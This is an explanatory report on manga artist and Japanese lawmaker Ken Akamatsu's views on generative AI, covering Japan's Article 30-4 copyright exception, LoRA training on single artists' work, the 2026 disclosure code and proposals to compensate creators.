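# Ken Akamatsu on generative AI: promoting the technology while protecting creators

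## Who is Ken Akamatsu, and what does Japanese law allow AI developers to do?

Ken Akamatsu, born in 1968, is a Japanese manga artist and politician. He has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) since July 2022, and has been a parliamentary vice-minister at the Digital Agency since September 2026. Akamatsu regards generative AI, software that produces images or text on request, as a tool. He opposes a general ban on it but wants action against people who use it to impersonate particular artists or free-ride on their work. Much of this position depends on Japanese copyright law, which already gives AI developers considerable freedom.

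### Career and offices

Akamatsu debuted professionally in 1993. His best-known series are the romantic comedy *Love Hina* (1998–2001) and *Negima!* (2003–2012), which both ran in *Weekly Shōnen Magazine*. By 2022 his manga had more than 50 million copies in circulation worldwide.

He also founded J-Comi, a legal site that carried advertising and offered out-of-print manga for free. For its test run in 2010, Akamatsu posted all 14 volumes of *Love Hina* for a month, with six pages of advertisements and no copy protection. Two of the largest manga publishers, Kodansha and Shueisha, then began working with the site. The site, by then called Manga Library Z, shut down in November 2024 after it lost its payment services because of trouble with credit card companies, according to Mateo in *Ken Akamatsu Hands Over Duties to New Parliamentary Vice-Minister*.

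Akamatsu became a managing director of the Japan Cartoonists Association in 2018 and ran for parliament in 2022 on a promise to protect free expression in manga, anime and games. He received 528,029 votes, the most of any individual candidate on the national slate, according to Book and Film Globe's *From Manga to Politics*. He became the first manga creator in the national parliament.

In November 2024 the government of Shigeru Ishiba appointed Akamatsu parliamentary vice-minister for education, culture, sports, science and technology. That ministry oversees the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is in charge of copyright. He left the post in late October 2025 and joined the upper house's education, culture and science committee the same day. On 18 September 2026 he returned to government with posts at the Digital Agency and the Cabinet Office. *日本公布副大臣及大臣政務官名單 2人曾以自民黨青年局長身份率團訪台* (詹, 2026)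 reported the list of 28 parliamentary vice-ministers that the government published that day, which included him.

These are junior posts. Under the Digital Agency's founding act, a parliamentary vice-minister helps the minister with particular policies that the minister chooses. The lawmaker Taro Yamada quoted this provision when he took the same two posts, in taroyamada.jp's *デジタル大臣政務官 兼 内閣府大臣政務官 に拝命しました* (2022). A parliamentary vice-minister cannot stand in for an absent minister.

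### A record of opposing wider copyright

Akamatsu's political activity began with fan-made comics. Japan has a large scene of *dōjinshi*, self-published works that often borrow characters from commercial series, and publishers have mostly tolerated it. As a student Akamatsu sold his own at Comiket, a fair for such comics. In 2011 he warned that copyright changes under discussion in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade talks would "destroy" such derivative works. His last series, *UQ Holder!*, was the first to carry a "Dōjin Mark", a sign he had promoted that lets authors tell fans they may make their own versions.

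In 2013 Akamatsu joined other creators in opposing an amendment to the child pornography law. Opponents said early drafts made no distinction between real children and drawings. Parliament passed the amendment in 2014 without a ban on explicit manga and anime. In 2019 he and the Cartoonists Association objected to a plan to outlaw downloading illegally posted images, which would also have covered screenshots.

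Book and Film Globe, in an opinionated profile, described a common concern in Akamatsu's campaigns, that wider definitions of copyright and pornography would have left artists on the margins unable to work without the risk of breaking the law. He has made that argument for a decade, so he has reason to be wary of new copyright powers over AI, even when fellow artists ask for them.

### Article 30-4

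To train an image generator, a developer copies image files into a data set and feeds them to a program. The law counts this as reproduction, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Tatsuhiro Ueno explains in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that even copying inside a company can infringe. Ueno is a law professor at Waseda University who sat on the subcommittee that drafted the official guidance on the subject.

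Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act removes the need for permission in many such cases. It lets anyone use a work, in any way and to the extent necessary, when the aim is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the article's examples.

The Cultural Council's guidance, *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), usually titled the General Understanding on AI and Copyright in English, gives the reasoning behind this. People pay for a work to read, watch or hear it. Copying a painting to test a camera or printer takes no paying viewers away from the painter, and neither does copying many pictures to extract statistical patterns. The volume of copying does not matter either, since machine learning needs a lot of data.

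Japan adopted a copyright exception for data analysis in 2009, before any other country, and widened it in a 2018 amendment that took effect in January 2019. According to Ueno, it is broader than its foreign counterparts. Companies can use it as freely as universities, for any purpose, and don't need to have had lawful access to the works.

Article 30-4 also neither requires developers to get the owner's agreement before training (opt-in) nor lets the owner refuse (opt-out). It still applies to a picture that the artist has labelled "no AI training". Website operators may block the programs that collect training data, but under Article 30-4 a block matters mainly where the site sells, or evidently plans to sell, a database for analysis.

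### The proviso

Article 30-4's permission does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The Cultural Council judges this by asking whether the use competes with the owner's market for the work or blocks a future one. The agreed example is narrow. If someone sells a database organized for data analysis, a developer may not copy it for analysis without paying.

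Artists' main worry is that a model trained on one person's pictures will flood the market with cheap substitutes. The subcommittee could not agree on whether the proviso covers this. Its prevailing view was that the proviso does not apply where the new pictures share only a style with the old ones, even if they take over the demand for the artist's work. There were also a "certain number" of opinions that lost demand could be enough for it to apply. Ueno reports that this is the only passage where the cautious minority's view appears in the main text rather than a footnote.

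Ueno sides with the majority. Copyright does not protect against competition in style, so Ueno argues that losing business to it can hardly count as unreasonable harm to a copyright interest. Ueno compares this to software, where a developer may take apart a rival's program to learn its unprotected methods and then win customers with a new program. Ueno also fears that a wide proviso would discourage specialized models. These arguments are serious, but Ueno is a committed advocate of the exception and has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning".

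### Why a style has no protection

Copyright covers concrete expression, such as the lines and composition of a particular drawing, but not ideas. The Cultural Council counts an artist's style as an idea. Anyone may therefore draw large-eyed heroines in the style of *Love Hina*, by hand or with AI, but may not reproduce an actual panel. The council reasons that ownership of ideas would restrict other people's expression and scholarship, and that leaving ideas free produces more works. Akamatsu had defended fan artists for a reason similar to the first.

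The line is hard to draw in practice, and courts decide case by case. The council also accepts that, apart from copyright, someone who generates pictures in another artist's style could be liable under ordinary tort law if they intentionally or negligently harm that artist's business or personal interests.

### Base models and LoRAs

How the law treats an imitation often depends on how someone built the model that made it. A base model is a large image generator trained on a very large collection of works by many people. It uses grids of numbers, called weight matrices, to turn a written request into a picture step by step. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to make the results fit the examples better. The finished model normally holds patterns drawn from the whole collection, and the council does not usually regard it as a copy of those works.

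A base model may be only mediocre at drawing a particular character. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can improve it while training far fewer values than full retraining. For example, full retraining would adjust all 1,000,000 entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), with 8,000 entries each. Their product, BA, is a 1,000 by 1,000 correction, so the model can use W + BA in place of W.

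The trainer has to learn only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent of the original million. The 8 is the add-on's "rank". A lower rank means a smaller file and a simpler correction.

A few images can be enough to train a LoRA add-on, which users can share as a small file. It works only with a base model, which supplies the general ability to draw. A picture made with a LoRA therefore depends on two rounds of training, and the law may permit one but not the other.

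### Training on one creator's work

Article 30-4 clearly covers ordinary training of a base model, but it may not cover further training on a small set of works. This is because, separately from its proviso, the article applies only where nobody intends to enjoy the works. A developer who analyses pictures and also intends the model to reproduce their expression therefore loses the permission altogether. The clearest case in the Cultural Council's guidance is deliberate overfitting, which means training a model on a few examples until it repeats them.

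The council also discusses training on one creator's works, and names LoRA as an example of the technique. If the pictures have only a style in common, and the trainer wants only that style, Article 30-4 still applies. But a small set of pictures by one artist may also share creative expression, and a person who trains an add-on to reproduce that expression needs the artist's permission. In its English summary of the Agency for Cultural Affairs' August 2024 slides, AXIES, a Japanese association for computing in universities, lists this case among the uses that Article 30-4 does not cover.

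Whether the training is allowed then depends on the trainer's purpose, which is difficult to prove. Later events can serve as evidence. A single output that resembles a training picture is not normally enough, but if a model produces such pictures remarkably often, that suggests the trainer intended to copy. The subcommittee added the word "remarkably" after Ueno objected that the December 2023 draft, which lacked it, might make developers feel obliged to prevent any frequent resemblance. Resemblances that users deliberately provoke do not count against the developer.

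If no exception applies, the artist can seek an injunction, and also damages if the trainer acted intentionally or negligently. A court could order the trainer to remove the works from a data set likely to be reused. It would not usually order the trainer to destroy a model. The Cultural Council thinks it might if the model is highly likely to produce pictures similar to those it learned from, a description that fits a narrow add-on much better than a base model.

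Hobbyists can also rely on the separate exception for private copying, which lets a person copy pictures at home to train a model for personal use, whether or not Article 30-4 applies. It does not let that person share the collected pictures with others as a data set.

### Similarity and dependence

An AI-generated picture can infringe copyright even if the model was trained lawfully. Japanese courts apply the same test to it as to a hand-drawn picture, and infringement requires both similarity and dependence. Similarity means a viewer can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier work's expression in the new one. A shared style or subject is not enough. Dependence means the maker based the new work on the earlier one, so someone who independently arrives at the same drawing does not infringe.

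AI complicates dependence, because users rarely know what a model has learned from. The Cultural Council therefore distinguishes cases by what the user knew and what the training data contained:

| Situation | Dependence |
|---|---|
| The user knew the work, for example by feeding the picture itself or its title into the model | Present |
| The user did not know the work, but it was in the training data | Normally presumed |
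| The user did not know the work, and it was not in the training data | Absent; the resemblance is a coincidence |

Because of the presumption in the middle row, artists do not have to show that the user had ever seen their work. A user can rebut the presumption by showing that the system's safeguards keep the expression of training works out of its output. Users who infringe unknowingly and without negligence face an injunction but not damages, though they may have to pay the equivalent of a licence fee.

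Developers can share the liability. The risk is greater for a company that knowingly collected its data from pirate sites, which matters in Japan because manga publishers there lose heavily to piracy.

### The standing of the guidance

The General Understanding is soft law, meaning that it is not legally binding. The council published it on 15 March 2024, after seven meetings and 24,938 public comments, because artists and companies wanted answers and had hardly any court rulings to rely on. It states that interpreting copyright law is a matter for the courts, so a judge could still take a stricter or looser view of LoRAs.

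The council said it would keep following court cases and technology and would consider revising the text if necessary. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 progress report, *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026), still lists the March 2024 text as current, although it records a March 2026 update to the government's general AI guidelines for businesses.

The main follow-up on copyright is the Agency for Cultural Affairs' *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024), dated 31 July, which gives practical advice for each group. Ueno finds one piece of this advice misleading. The agency tells artists that they can legally prevent training by selling their works as part of a database for AI, but on Ueno's reading the proviso would then protect the database and not the individual pictures.

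On 25 August 2026 the government added a code of principles for generative AI companies. The code is also voluntary, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). Companies that accept all or part of it notify the government and describe on their websites what types of data they train on and how they collect them. The code does not change what Article 30-4 permits.

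## Why does Akamatsu promote generative AI and oppose a general ban?

Akamatsu made his case for generative AI in a speech on 10 June 2023, eleven months after his election. He argued that AI can help artists, and that the legal restrictions many of them wanted would come too late, be hard to enforce or hold back Japanese technology. He responded to four specific demands, none of them for an outright ban. The closest was compulsory opt-in, which would require developers to leave out of their training data every work whose owner they could not find or persuade.

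Akamatsu spoke at a conference on AI and copyright that RCLIP, an intellectual property research centre at Waseda University, ran with law schools in New York and Hong Kong. More than 1,000 people attended, about 200 of them in person, according to RCLIP's *US-Asia Comparative Copyright Law Roundtable* (2023). He spoke both as a lawmaker and as an executive director of the Cartoonists Association (Akamatsu, 2023). He was also deputy secretary-general of an LDP project team on AI and had questioned OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft at hearings.

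An English translation of the speech is on a Japanese wiki, so the exact wording is the translator's. A critic has added notes that dispute some of the speech's claims.

### A tool for artists

Akamatsu acknowledged that most creators he had heard from disliked image generators. They resented how easily other people could extract elements of their designs and profit from them. They also feared that fewer people would practise drawing, and that some people would turn illustrations into child pornography or fake news. He said he received dozens of messages a day, mainly from beginner and intermediate illustrators.

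Akamatsu himself thought AI was useful to people who already make art. He said it could do the tedious work and leave more time for creative work. It could also suggest colours and poses, which he thought would help artists who had become confined to one style. He said that game companies already used it for character line art and textures, and that manga artists used AI pictures as references. According to the critic's notes, the game examples were prototypes that no company had officially adopted, and the claim about manga was unsourced. Akamatsu gave no figures for either, so this part of his case rested on his knowledge of the trade.

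Akamatsu objected to people using AI to pass as artists. He ran a recruitment site for manga assistants and expected that people who could not draw would apply and let AI do the drawing. He wanted the site's terms of service to prohibit this.

Akamatsu also knew people who could no longer draw because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease, and hoped that AI would let them draw in their own style again. They would need a model trained on one person's pictures, the same kind that imitators use. A ban on such models would also stop these artists from using them, while a rule requiring the artist's consent would not. The example is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't justify training on the work of artists who object.

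He also hoped for reliable Japanese models built from high-quality data sets. He expected them to spread the designs of Japanese manga, anime and games and to give the country's language and culture a larger presence. He said this depended on paying creators properly, although Article 30-4 does not require it.

Akamatsu preferred zoning to a ban, with some sites restricting AI while others experimented with it. Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing illustrations, was trying to restrict AI use, and he welcomed this because it would reassure anxious artists. He added that separating the sites might give researchers time to improve watermarks and ways of detecting AI pictures.

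### Amending the proviso

Many artists wanted parliament to amend the proviso of Article 30-4 to clarify which training it forbids. Akamatsu replied that the existing proviso needed a clear interpretation first. Amending a law takes years, and he estimated that even if lawmakers started at once, they could not deal with the matter until 2025, which was too slow for artists who were already complaining.

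This advice worked fairly well at first. The Cultural Council published its guidance nine months later and clarified when training an add-on needs permission. But its members still disagreed about whether the proviso covers sales lost to imitations of style. More guidance may not resolve that disagreement, but a court or parliament could. The time needed to change the law justified starting with guidance in 2023, but now that 2025 has passed, it doesn't justify leaving the law alone indefinitely.

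### Opt-in

Akamatsu was more reluctant about a legal requirement to get permission before training. He expected that a rule for images would also have to cover text, and said no other country had such a system. He argued that a Japanese rule would have no effect if other countries promoted unlicensed training, and that it could slow down technology and leave many loopholes.

The point about other countries is a strong one, because a company could train a model abroad on Japanese manga and people in Japan could then use it over the internet. But a government can set conditions for offering a service in its market, wherever the training took place. The code of principles that Japan adopted in August 2026 has this kind of reach. The version that went to the government's expert panel, *プリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）* (2026), applies to foreign companies if people in Japan can use their systems. The code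 is voluntary. A binding version would be hard to enforce against model files that anyone can download, but it could still reach large companies that want Japanese customers.

Foreign competition is also a weaker objection when someone in Japan trains a LoRA on a single illustrator's work. That person needs permission from only one artist, and a rule limited to such cases would barely affect the developers of base models.

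### Opt-out

Some artists wanted the right to have their pictures removed from what a model had learned. Akamatsu answered that this is technically difficult because base models and LoRA files contain matrices that describe how to remove noise from an image, not the pictures themselves.

This is broadly correct. During training, a program adds noise to a picture and adjusts the model to get better at removing it. If θ stands for all the numbers in the model and x for one picture, each step replaces θ with

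θ − η∇L(θ, x),

where L measures the model's error on x, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The next picture then changes the numbers again, starting from where x left them. After millions of steps, no separate part of θ belongs to x, and reversing the original step would not undo its influence on all the later ones. The dependable way to remove a picture is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a base model.

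The difficulty is much smaller for a LoRA trained on one artist, because its owner can delete the file. It also doesn't apply to future training, where a developer only has to leave a picture out of the next data set. European Union law already relies on developers leaving works out. The 2019 copyright directive allows commercial data mining unless the copyright owner has reserved the work, which for online works means a machine-readable notice. The lawyer Takashi Nakazaki (2026), comparing EU and American law, explains that the EU has since supplemented that exception with the AI Act to strengthen transparency and the protection of rights.

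Google already offers something similar, a setting called "Google-Extended" that lets website operators choose whether the company may use their content for training, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社*. In November 2025 a member of the government's expert panel proposed a limited opt-out in the Copyright Act that would require AI developers to respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site automated programs may collect. The member pointed out that Japanese copyright rules already require this of search engines, according to the official summary of the meeting.

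An opt-out of this kind would have gaps. Illustrators who post on someone else's site do not control that site's robots.txt file, and other people may repost their pictures elsewhere. It also would not stop a hobbyist from saving twenty drawings by hand to train a LoRA. These gaps limit what an opt-out can achieve, but the technical problem Akamatsu described is no reason to refuse one for future models.

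### Disclosure and the 2026 code

Akamatsu was most sympathetic to the demand that developers disclose what their models were trained on. He thought compulsory disclosure would be hard to enforce, but he liked the idea because knowing whose works were used would make it possible to pay those creators fairly. Because a new law would take years, he wanted soft law first.

The government eventually chose soft law too. A Cabinet Office panel began work on AI and intellectual property in October 2023, and a draft code went out for public comment in December 2025. The panel approved a revised draft on 18 August 2026, and the government adopted the code a week later, about three weeks before Akamatsu returned to office. The code carries no penalties. A company that accepts it either complies with each principle or explains why it does not, a method the government borrowed from corporate governance.

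Companies should publish general information about their models and data. They should also answer copyright owners who are taking or preparing legal action and ask whether a particular web address was in the training data. Users may ask the same question if they notice that something they generated resembles another person's work, provided they supply the output and the prompt.

The answers could help an artist establish dependence in court, but they may not be very precise. In the August draft, the typical question is whether the developer collected data from the domain where the artist posted a work. According to a footnote, owners are not meant to ask whether the developer collected the work itself. An artist who posts on a site with millions of pictures may therefore learn only that the developer collected data from that site.

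The Cabinet Office began accepting filings on 26 October 2026, and five companies filed that day. OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft, which Akamatsu had questioned in 2023, were not among them, though companies may have joined since. 春夏冬 compared how three of the five would handle questions about particular web addresses:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Google | Declines; its models do not store source data or web addresses, it has no reliable way to confirm that it used a particular address, and disclosure could reveal trade secrets or safety information |
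| ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company | Declines; it does not hold the addresses from which its training data came, but has published part of the data |
| SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary | Will answer within what it judges reasonable, depending on its records |

Google's point about storage resembles Akamatsu's answer on opt-out but is less convincing here, because even if a model contains no pictures, its developer may still have a list of the sites its training pictures came from. Under the code, companies are asked to report whether they keep training logs for a certain period, and SB Intuitions evidently expects to be able to answer some questions from its own records.

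It is also unclear who would decide whether Google's explanation is good enough. Under the code, a company that has no system for answering questions must say when it will have one. It may decline to answer, however, if it gives grounds for saying that disclosure is technically impossible. The Cabinet Office checks that a company is in business and has published its statement but, according to the official filing form, does not check the statement against the code.

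### Objections to the code

Critics on the artists' side say the code is too weak. *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the newspaper of the opposition Japanese Communist Party, called it a gutted regulation that strongly reflected the wishes of AI companies, and pointed out that none of the principles compels a company to reveal sensitive information. In *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, an article on the gaming site AUTOMATON, Amber V (2026) reported wider public scepticism about a non-binding code. Some of the 2,161 public comments on the first draft asked for binding rules, or for legislation if enough companies ignored the code, according to the Cabinet Office's summary (2026).

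The panel had similar doubts. At the November 2025 meeting, a member worried that Japanese companies would feel obliged to comply while the largest platforms ignored the code or merely explained why they weren't complying. At the August meeting, Atsushi Okada doubted that companies would volunteer information to someone who was, or soon would be, in a dispute with them. An official replied that legislation might become necessary, depending on how the code worked in practice. No company had filed when these discussions took place, and Google's response bears out part of the earlier worry. The August discussion appears in the minutes, 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026).

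Businesses made the opposite complaint. The Japan Association of New Economy, a technology business group, thought the first draft would put companies operating in Japan at a serious disadvantage (*Submission of Comments on the Cabinet Office’s Draft*, 2026). It argued that answering individual questions would take up time that start-ups needed for development, and that details of training data were trade secrets. It also feared that the code would become compulsory in practice, because investors and the public might treat a refusal as a sign of bad faith. It wanted people who needed evidence for a lawsuit to get it through the courts, which can order the parties to keep it secret.

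The association also argued, and artists might agree, that creators want to know whether a developer used their works and to stop infringing output, and that details of a model's architecture help with neither. It expected few owners to use the question procedure, since they would first have to find a similar picture and prepare for legal action.

The government met some of the business objections before August. It exempted many systems that companies build for internal use and said that the code does not force anyone to disclose trade secrets or security information. The software industry group BSA (2026) welcomed the changes. But the government also deleted a special exception for open-source software, after both companies and copyright owners questioned it.

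After these changes, critics who call the policy too weak seem to have a stronger case than those who call it too burdensome. A company can decline the most demanding requests with a short explanation, as Google and ABEJA did. The worry about informal pressure is still reasonable, particularly for smaller Japanese companies that depend on local investors and customers.

The code also weakens Akamatsu's main argument for soft law, which was speed. In June 2023 he estimated that lawmakers could take up an amendment in 2025, but the voluntary code arrived in August 2026. A binding disclosure law might well have taken longer than he expected, and officials can revise a code more easily than a statute. Still, soft law took more than three years to produce a disclosure system, and that system does not yet serve his purpose, because a general description of training data does not identify the creators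 whom a company should pay.

### The Gennai manga

Since September 2026 Akamatsu has worked at the Digital Agency, which runs one of the government's largest AI projects. The project, Gennai, is a generative AI platform for about 180,000 government employees. In October the agency began adding tools that let employees build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始*.

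On 30 November the agency posted a manga by Akamatsu on X and Instagram. He drew Gennai as a human character who solves problems inside the government. ITmedia AI+ (2026) reported a mixed response online. Some readers found the character attractive and wanted him to be the agency's official mascot. Others said this was the wrong time to publish manga, ten days after the announcement of a data leak from Government Solution Service, a government IT service.

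ITmedia AI+ described criticism of the agency's priorities and the leak, not of AI art or copyright. The manga promotes AI for office work, which illustrators object to less than they do to image generation. Akamatsu used his skill as an artist to popularize AI, but the manga doesn't show whether he would still give the same answers on opt-in or disclosure as he did in 2023.

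## What does Akamatsu propose against misuse of individual artists' work?

Akamatsu wants artists to use existing law against AI pictures that copy their work, and he wants AI companies and users to pay the artists they benefit from. He also supports smaller measures, such as records of how someone made an image. He explained how the law applies to a single imitator when readers asked him about the manga artist Kishin Higuchi.

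### The Higuchi case

Higuchi, who draws *Ekijin no Karute*, discovered that a LoRA imitating his style was available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The case probably dates from 2024. In his comment on it, Akamatsu mentioned government work on AI and the publicity right, apparently meaning the panel that began meeting in October 2023.

According to the LoRA's Civitai page, its maker created all the training images and used no illustrator's copyrighted work. But Liu reported in *Manga Artist Ken Akamatsu Discusses Japanese Copyright Law and AI* that people had scraped Higuchi's work to generate images for profit.

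Higuchi asked two senior manga artists, George Morikawa and Kazuhiko Shimamoto, for advice. Peters reports in *Japanese Politician Suggests AI Protection Is Coming for Manga Artists* that the discovery left Higuchi depressed and that he disavowed all fan art of his series. Akamatsu had defended fan artists for more than a decade, and their work depends on the original artists tolerating it. If other artists react as Higuchi did, AI imitation could harm fan culture in the way Akamatsu had feared stricter copyright would.

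Akamatsu replied on social media that the maker's statement did not settle the matter. Even if nobody trained the LoRA on Higuchi's pictures, he said, making and using an image can infringe copyright if the image is similar to an existing work and dependent on it. He added that both the LoRA's developer and its users might be liable, and that the government was studying rights outside copyright, such as the publicity right.

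In Liu's English translation of this post, similarity alone is enough for infringement, while in Peters's, both conditions are required, as in Japanese law.

Akamatsu also linked to the Agency for Cultural Affairs' legal advice service, where lawyers answer questions about AI and copyright for free. Few users of the service were creators whose own work had been misused, according to a November 2024 note in *生成AI問題に関する相談窓口*, a page on a volunteer-run wiki about problems with generative AI. The wiki urged artists to save evidence, including web addresses, before contacting the lawyers.

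### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a base model on 100 million images. A hobbyist then trains a LoRA on thirty drawings by one artist and puts it online. A customer uses the LoRA to make a picture that closely copies one of the drawings, and sells it.

| Step | Probable legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the base model | Lawful | The company wants general patterns, not the expression in any particular drawing |
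| The hobbyist trains the LoRA | Doubtful | The answer depends on whether the hobbyist wanted only the artist's style or also the expression in the drawings |
| The customer sells the picture | Infringing | The picture resembles a drawing in the training data, so a court would normally presume dependence |

The LoRA is the hardest part to judge. If the thirty drawings show unrelated subjects and share only thin lines and pale colours, the hobbyist has probably copied only a style, and Article 30-4 still applies. If they all show the same heroine in the same costume, they also share creative expression, and the hobbyist may have needed the artist's permission, as the Agency for Cultural Affairs warns.

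The single copied picture would not prove the hobbyist's intent, so the artist would need evidence that the LoRA often produced copies. The private copying exception would not apply to a hobbyist who trained the LoRA to distribute it.

The customer has the weakest position, because someone who chose a LoRA labelled with the artist's name could hardly claim never to have heard of the artist. If the customer had made the picture at home and kept it there, the private copying exception would probably apply.

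The result also changes if the picture shows a new scene in the artist's style. The customer could then probably sell it without infringing copyright, even if the artist lost a commission as a result. Akamatsu acknowledged this problem in 2023, when he said artists would find it hard to win lawsuits over LoRAs that imitate their styles.

If the LoRA's maker told the truth about the training images, Higuchi's case differs from the example, and the artist could not point to the LoRA's training data to establish dependence. He would have to show that the user knew his work, that the base model had learned from it, or that the maker's own images copied it.

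The user would not necessarily have to know of the original. In *AIと著作権 ～依拠と類似性～* (2024), Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, gives the example of someone who copies a whole book automatically without looking inside, but still depends on an illustration printed in it. How far this reasoning extends to AI is unsettled, and *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性*, by 愛知靖之, describes an active debate among scholars about whether dependence should work differently for AI than for human artists. Akamatsu was therefore right that the maker's statement was not a complete defence, but Higuchi would still have had a lot to prove.

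### A fund paid for by AI companies

Lawsuits don't help an artist whose pictures a company used lawfully, so in his June 2023 speech Akamatsu suggested that AI companies pay creators as a group. He modelled the idea on YouTube's agreement with JASRAC, the Japanese society that collects music royalties. YouTube gives JASRAC a share of its revenue, and JASRAC decides how to divide the money among copyright owners.

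AI companies would likewise pay an organization of copyright owners. Akamatsu said he had asked OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft whether they were prepared to compensate creators, and all three had said yes. He did not think the organization could pay every creator directly, so he proposed a cultural fund to support manga, animation and illustration.

Direct payments would be difficult. If a company paid ¥1 billion for a model trained on 100 million images, an equal division would give ¥10 per image, so an illustrator with 300 pictures in the collection would receive ¥3,000. The organization would also have to identify and find all the illustrators, many of whom post under pseudonyms.

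Akamatsu conceded that a fund might not satisfy creators, that AI companies were losing money, and that nobody knew how large the payment should be. He also acknowledged that young artists often don't belong to any copyright organization. This problem is particularly serious because most of the complaints he received came from beginner and intermediate illustrators, who might get nothing from a body that represents established ones.

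The comparison with YouTube is also weak because YouTube needs permission to carry copyrighted songs, which JASRAC can sell, while Article 30-4 already lets AI companies train on most pictures without permission. The companies might contribute to protect their reputation, but an organization of illustrators could not pressure them by withholding a licence they do not need. Their friendly answers in 2023 therefore meant little without a contract or a change in the law.

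Yaniv Benhamou (2026), in *知的財産にタダ乗りするAI企業*, also looks to the music industry for a way to deal with AI companies that free-ride on other people's work.

### Official models

Akamatsu also proposed official models. A well-known artist would agree to let a company train a model on their work and offer it for a fee, most of which would go to the artist. Users who wanted that style could then choose an approved LoRA over an unofficial one.

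Akamatsu hoped that powerful, convenient official models would replace unofficial ones. He compared this to music and film, where services such as iTunes, Spotify and Netflix displaced CD ripping and file sharing. He wanted to combine official models with the fund.

This proposal solves some of the fund's problems. The artist gives consent, and the company can count how often customers use the model, so it knows whom to pay and how much. The proposal could also work without a new law. An official LoRA might be better than an unofficial one if the artist supplied high-quality originals, and businesses might pay for the official one to avoid legal trouble.

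Hobbyists have less reason to pay for official models than listeners had to pay for services like Spotify. File sharing was usually illegal, which helped legal services compete, but a LoRA that copies only an artist's style may be lawful. It is also a small file that people can download for free and run on their own computers. Spotify offered a huge catalogue in one place, while official models would need a separate agreement with each artist.

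Many artists might refuse. In a note on the translated speech, a critic cites a survey in which 66.5 percent of creators would not allow machine learning on their work, whatever the payment. The critic does not name the survey or give its date or number of participants, so the figure is weak evidence.

In a later survey by the Freelance League of Japan, 88.6 percent of 24,991 creators agreed that generative AI was a serious threat to their livelihood, according to AUTOMATON's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. Illustrators made up 54.2 percent of the sample and manga artists 15 percent. The responses to this question, the survey's best known, do not show whether artists would sell licences. An artist could see AI as a threat and still sell one, perhaps because the imitations were going to appear anyway.

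If the 66.5 percent figure is roughly right, official models could still earn money for the remaining third, but they wouldn't help the majority. An artist who refuses to license a model has no official version to compete with the unofficial ones. Akamatsu's remedy would therefore fail the people who object most strongly to imitation, who would need a right to stop unofficial LoRAs.

It is unclear whether anyone has built either scheme as Akamatsu described it. In the speech, he did not specify an operator, price or starting date, and the critic complained in the notes that there was no specific plan for paying licence fees. Other people have since tried parts of the idea.

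In March 2024 the manga artist Reiji Miyajima posted an AI picture of a character from his series *Rent-A-Girlfriend*, according to Sportskeeda's *Should AI in Anime & Manga worry you?* (2024). He had trained the model on his own drawings. Niche Gamer's *Rent-a-Girlfriend creator plays with AI art, fans conflicted* reported that most fans were supportive, though some preferred his actual drawings. His experiment suggests that a willing artist can get a usable model, but he was not selling access to his.

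The company Visual Bank has assembled a dataset of one million manga pages with permission from artists and publishers. In *AIに「使われた分だけ払う」はなぜ難しい？*, Atsushi Matsumoto (2026) discusses the dataset as a possible way to pay copyright owners, because it is difficult to pay them according to how much an AI system uses each work. The dataset is closer to Akamatsu's hope for high-quality Japanese training data than to an official model of one artist's style.

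### Records and separate sites

Akamatsu also wanted the government to issue guidelines for developers and users. He thought developers should make transparent tools that return licence fees to copyright owners. He cited Adobe's image generator Firefly as an example because Adobe had promised to support customers of the enterprise version who were sued over pictures they made with it.

Akamatsu said users should keep a record of the tools they used and how they made a picture. He mentioned the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project that attaches such records to image files. A program can digitally sign the record so that others can check whether anyone has altered it.

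These records would help artists prove they drew something themselves. They are less useful for catching imitators, who can remove the record by taking a screenshot. A missing record also proves nothing, since most existing drawings have none.

Separate sites for AI and human work were already appearing when Akamatsu spoke. Pineda (2023) reported in *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content* that four Japanese platforms banned or restricted AI-generated content within two days in May 2023. All four called the measures temporary. DLsite and Ci-en still accepted work made with partial AI assistance.

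Creators use these platforms to sell work or collect money from fans, so a ban can take away some of an imitator's income even if the pictures are lawful. A ban is therefore one of the few measures here that apply to imitation of style. Platforms can also act faster than courts, but they have to identify AI pictures, and an imitator can move to another site.

Akamatsu takes the same approach to jobs. He has proposed a rule that would bar applicants on his site for manga assistants from using AI to draw. The rule would protect the artists who hire them from deception, but it would not stop a studio from using AI openly.

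### Voices, likenesses and names

The recruitment rule is Akamatsu's clearest statement about false authorship. He briefly mentioned the publicity right in the Higuchi post but did not explain what protection he wanted for voices or likenesses. The government has since gone much further on this subject.

The publicity right comes from court decisions. In a 2012 case about the pop duo Pink Lady, the Supreme Court held that people have an exclusive right to use the customer appeal of their name or likeness. Someone infringes this right by using a name or likeness solely to exploit that appeal. The court gave three examples: selling the likeness as a product in itself, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising.

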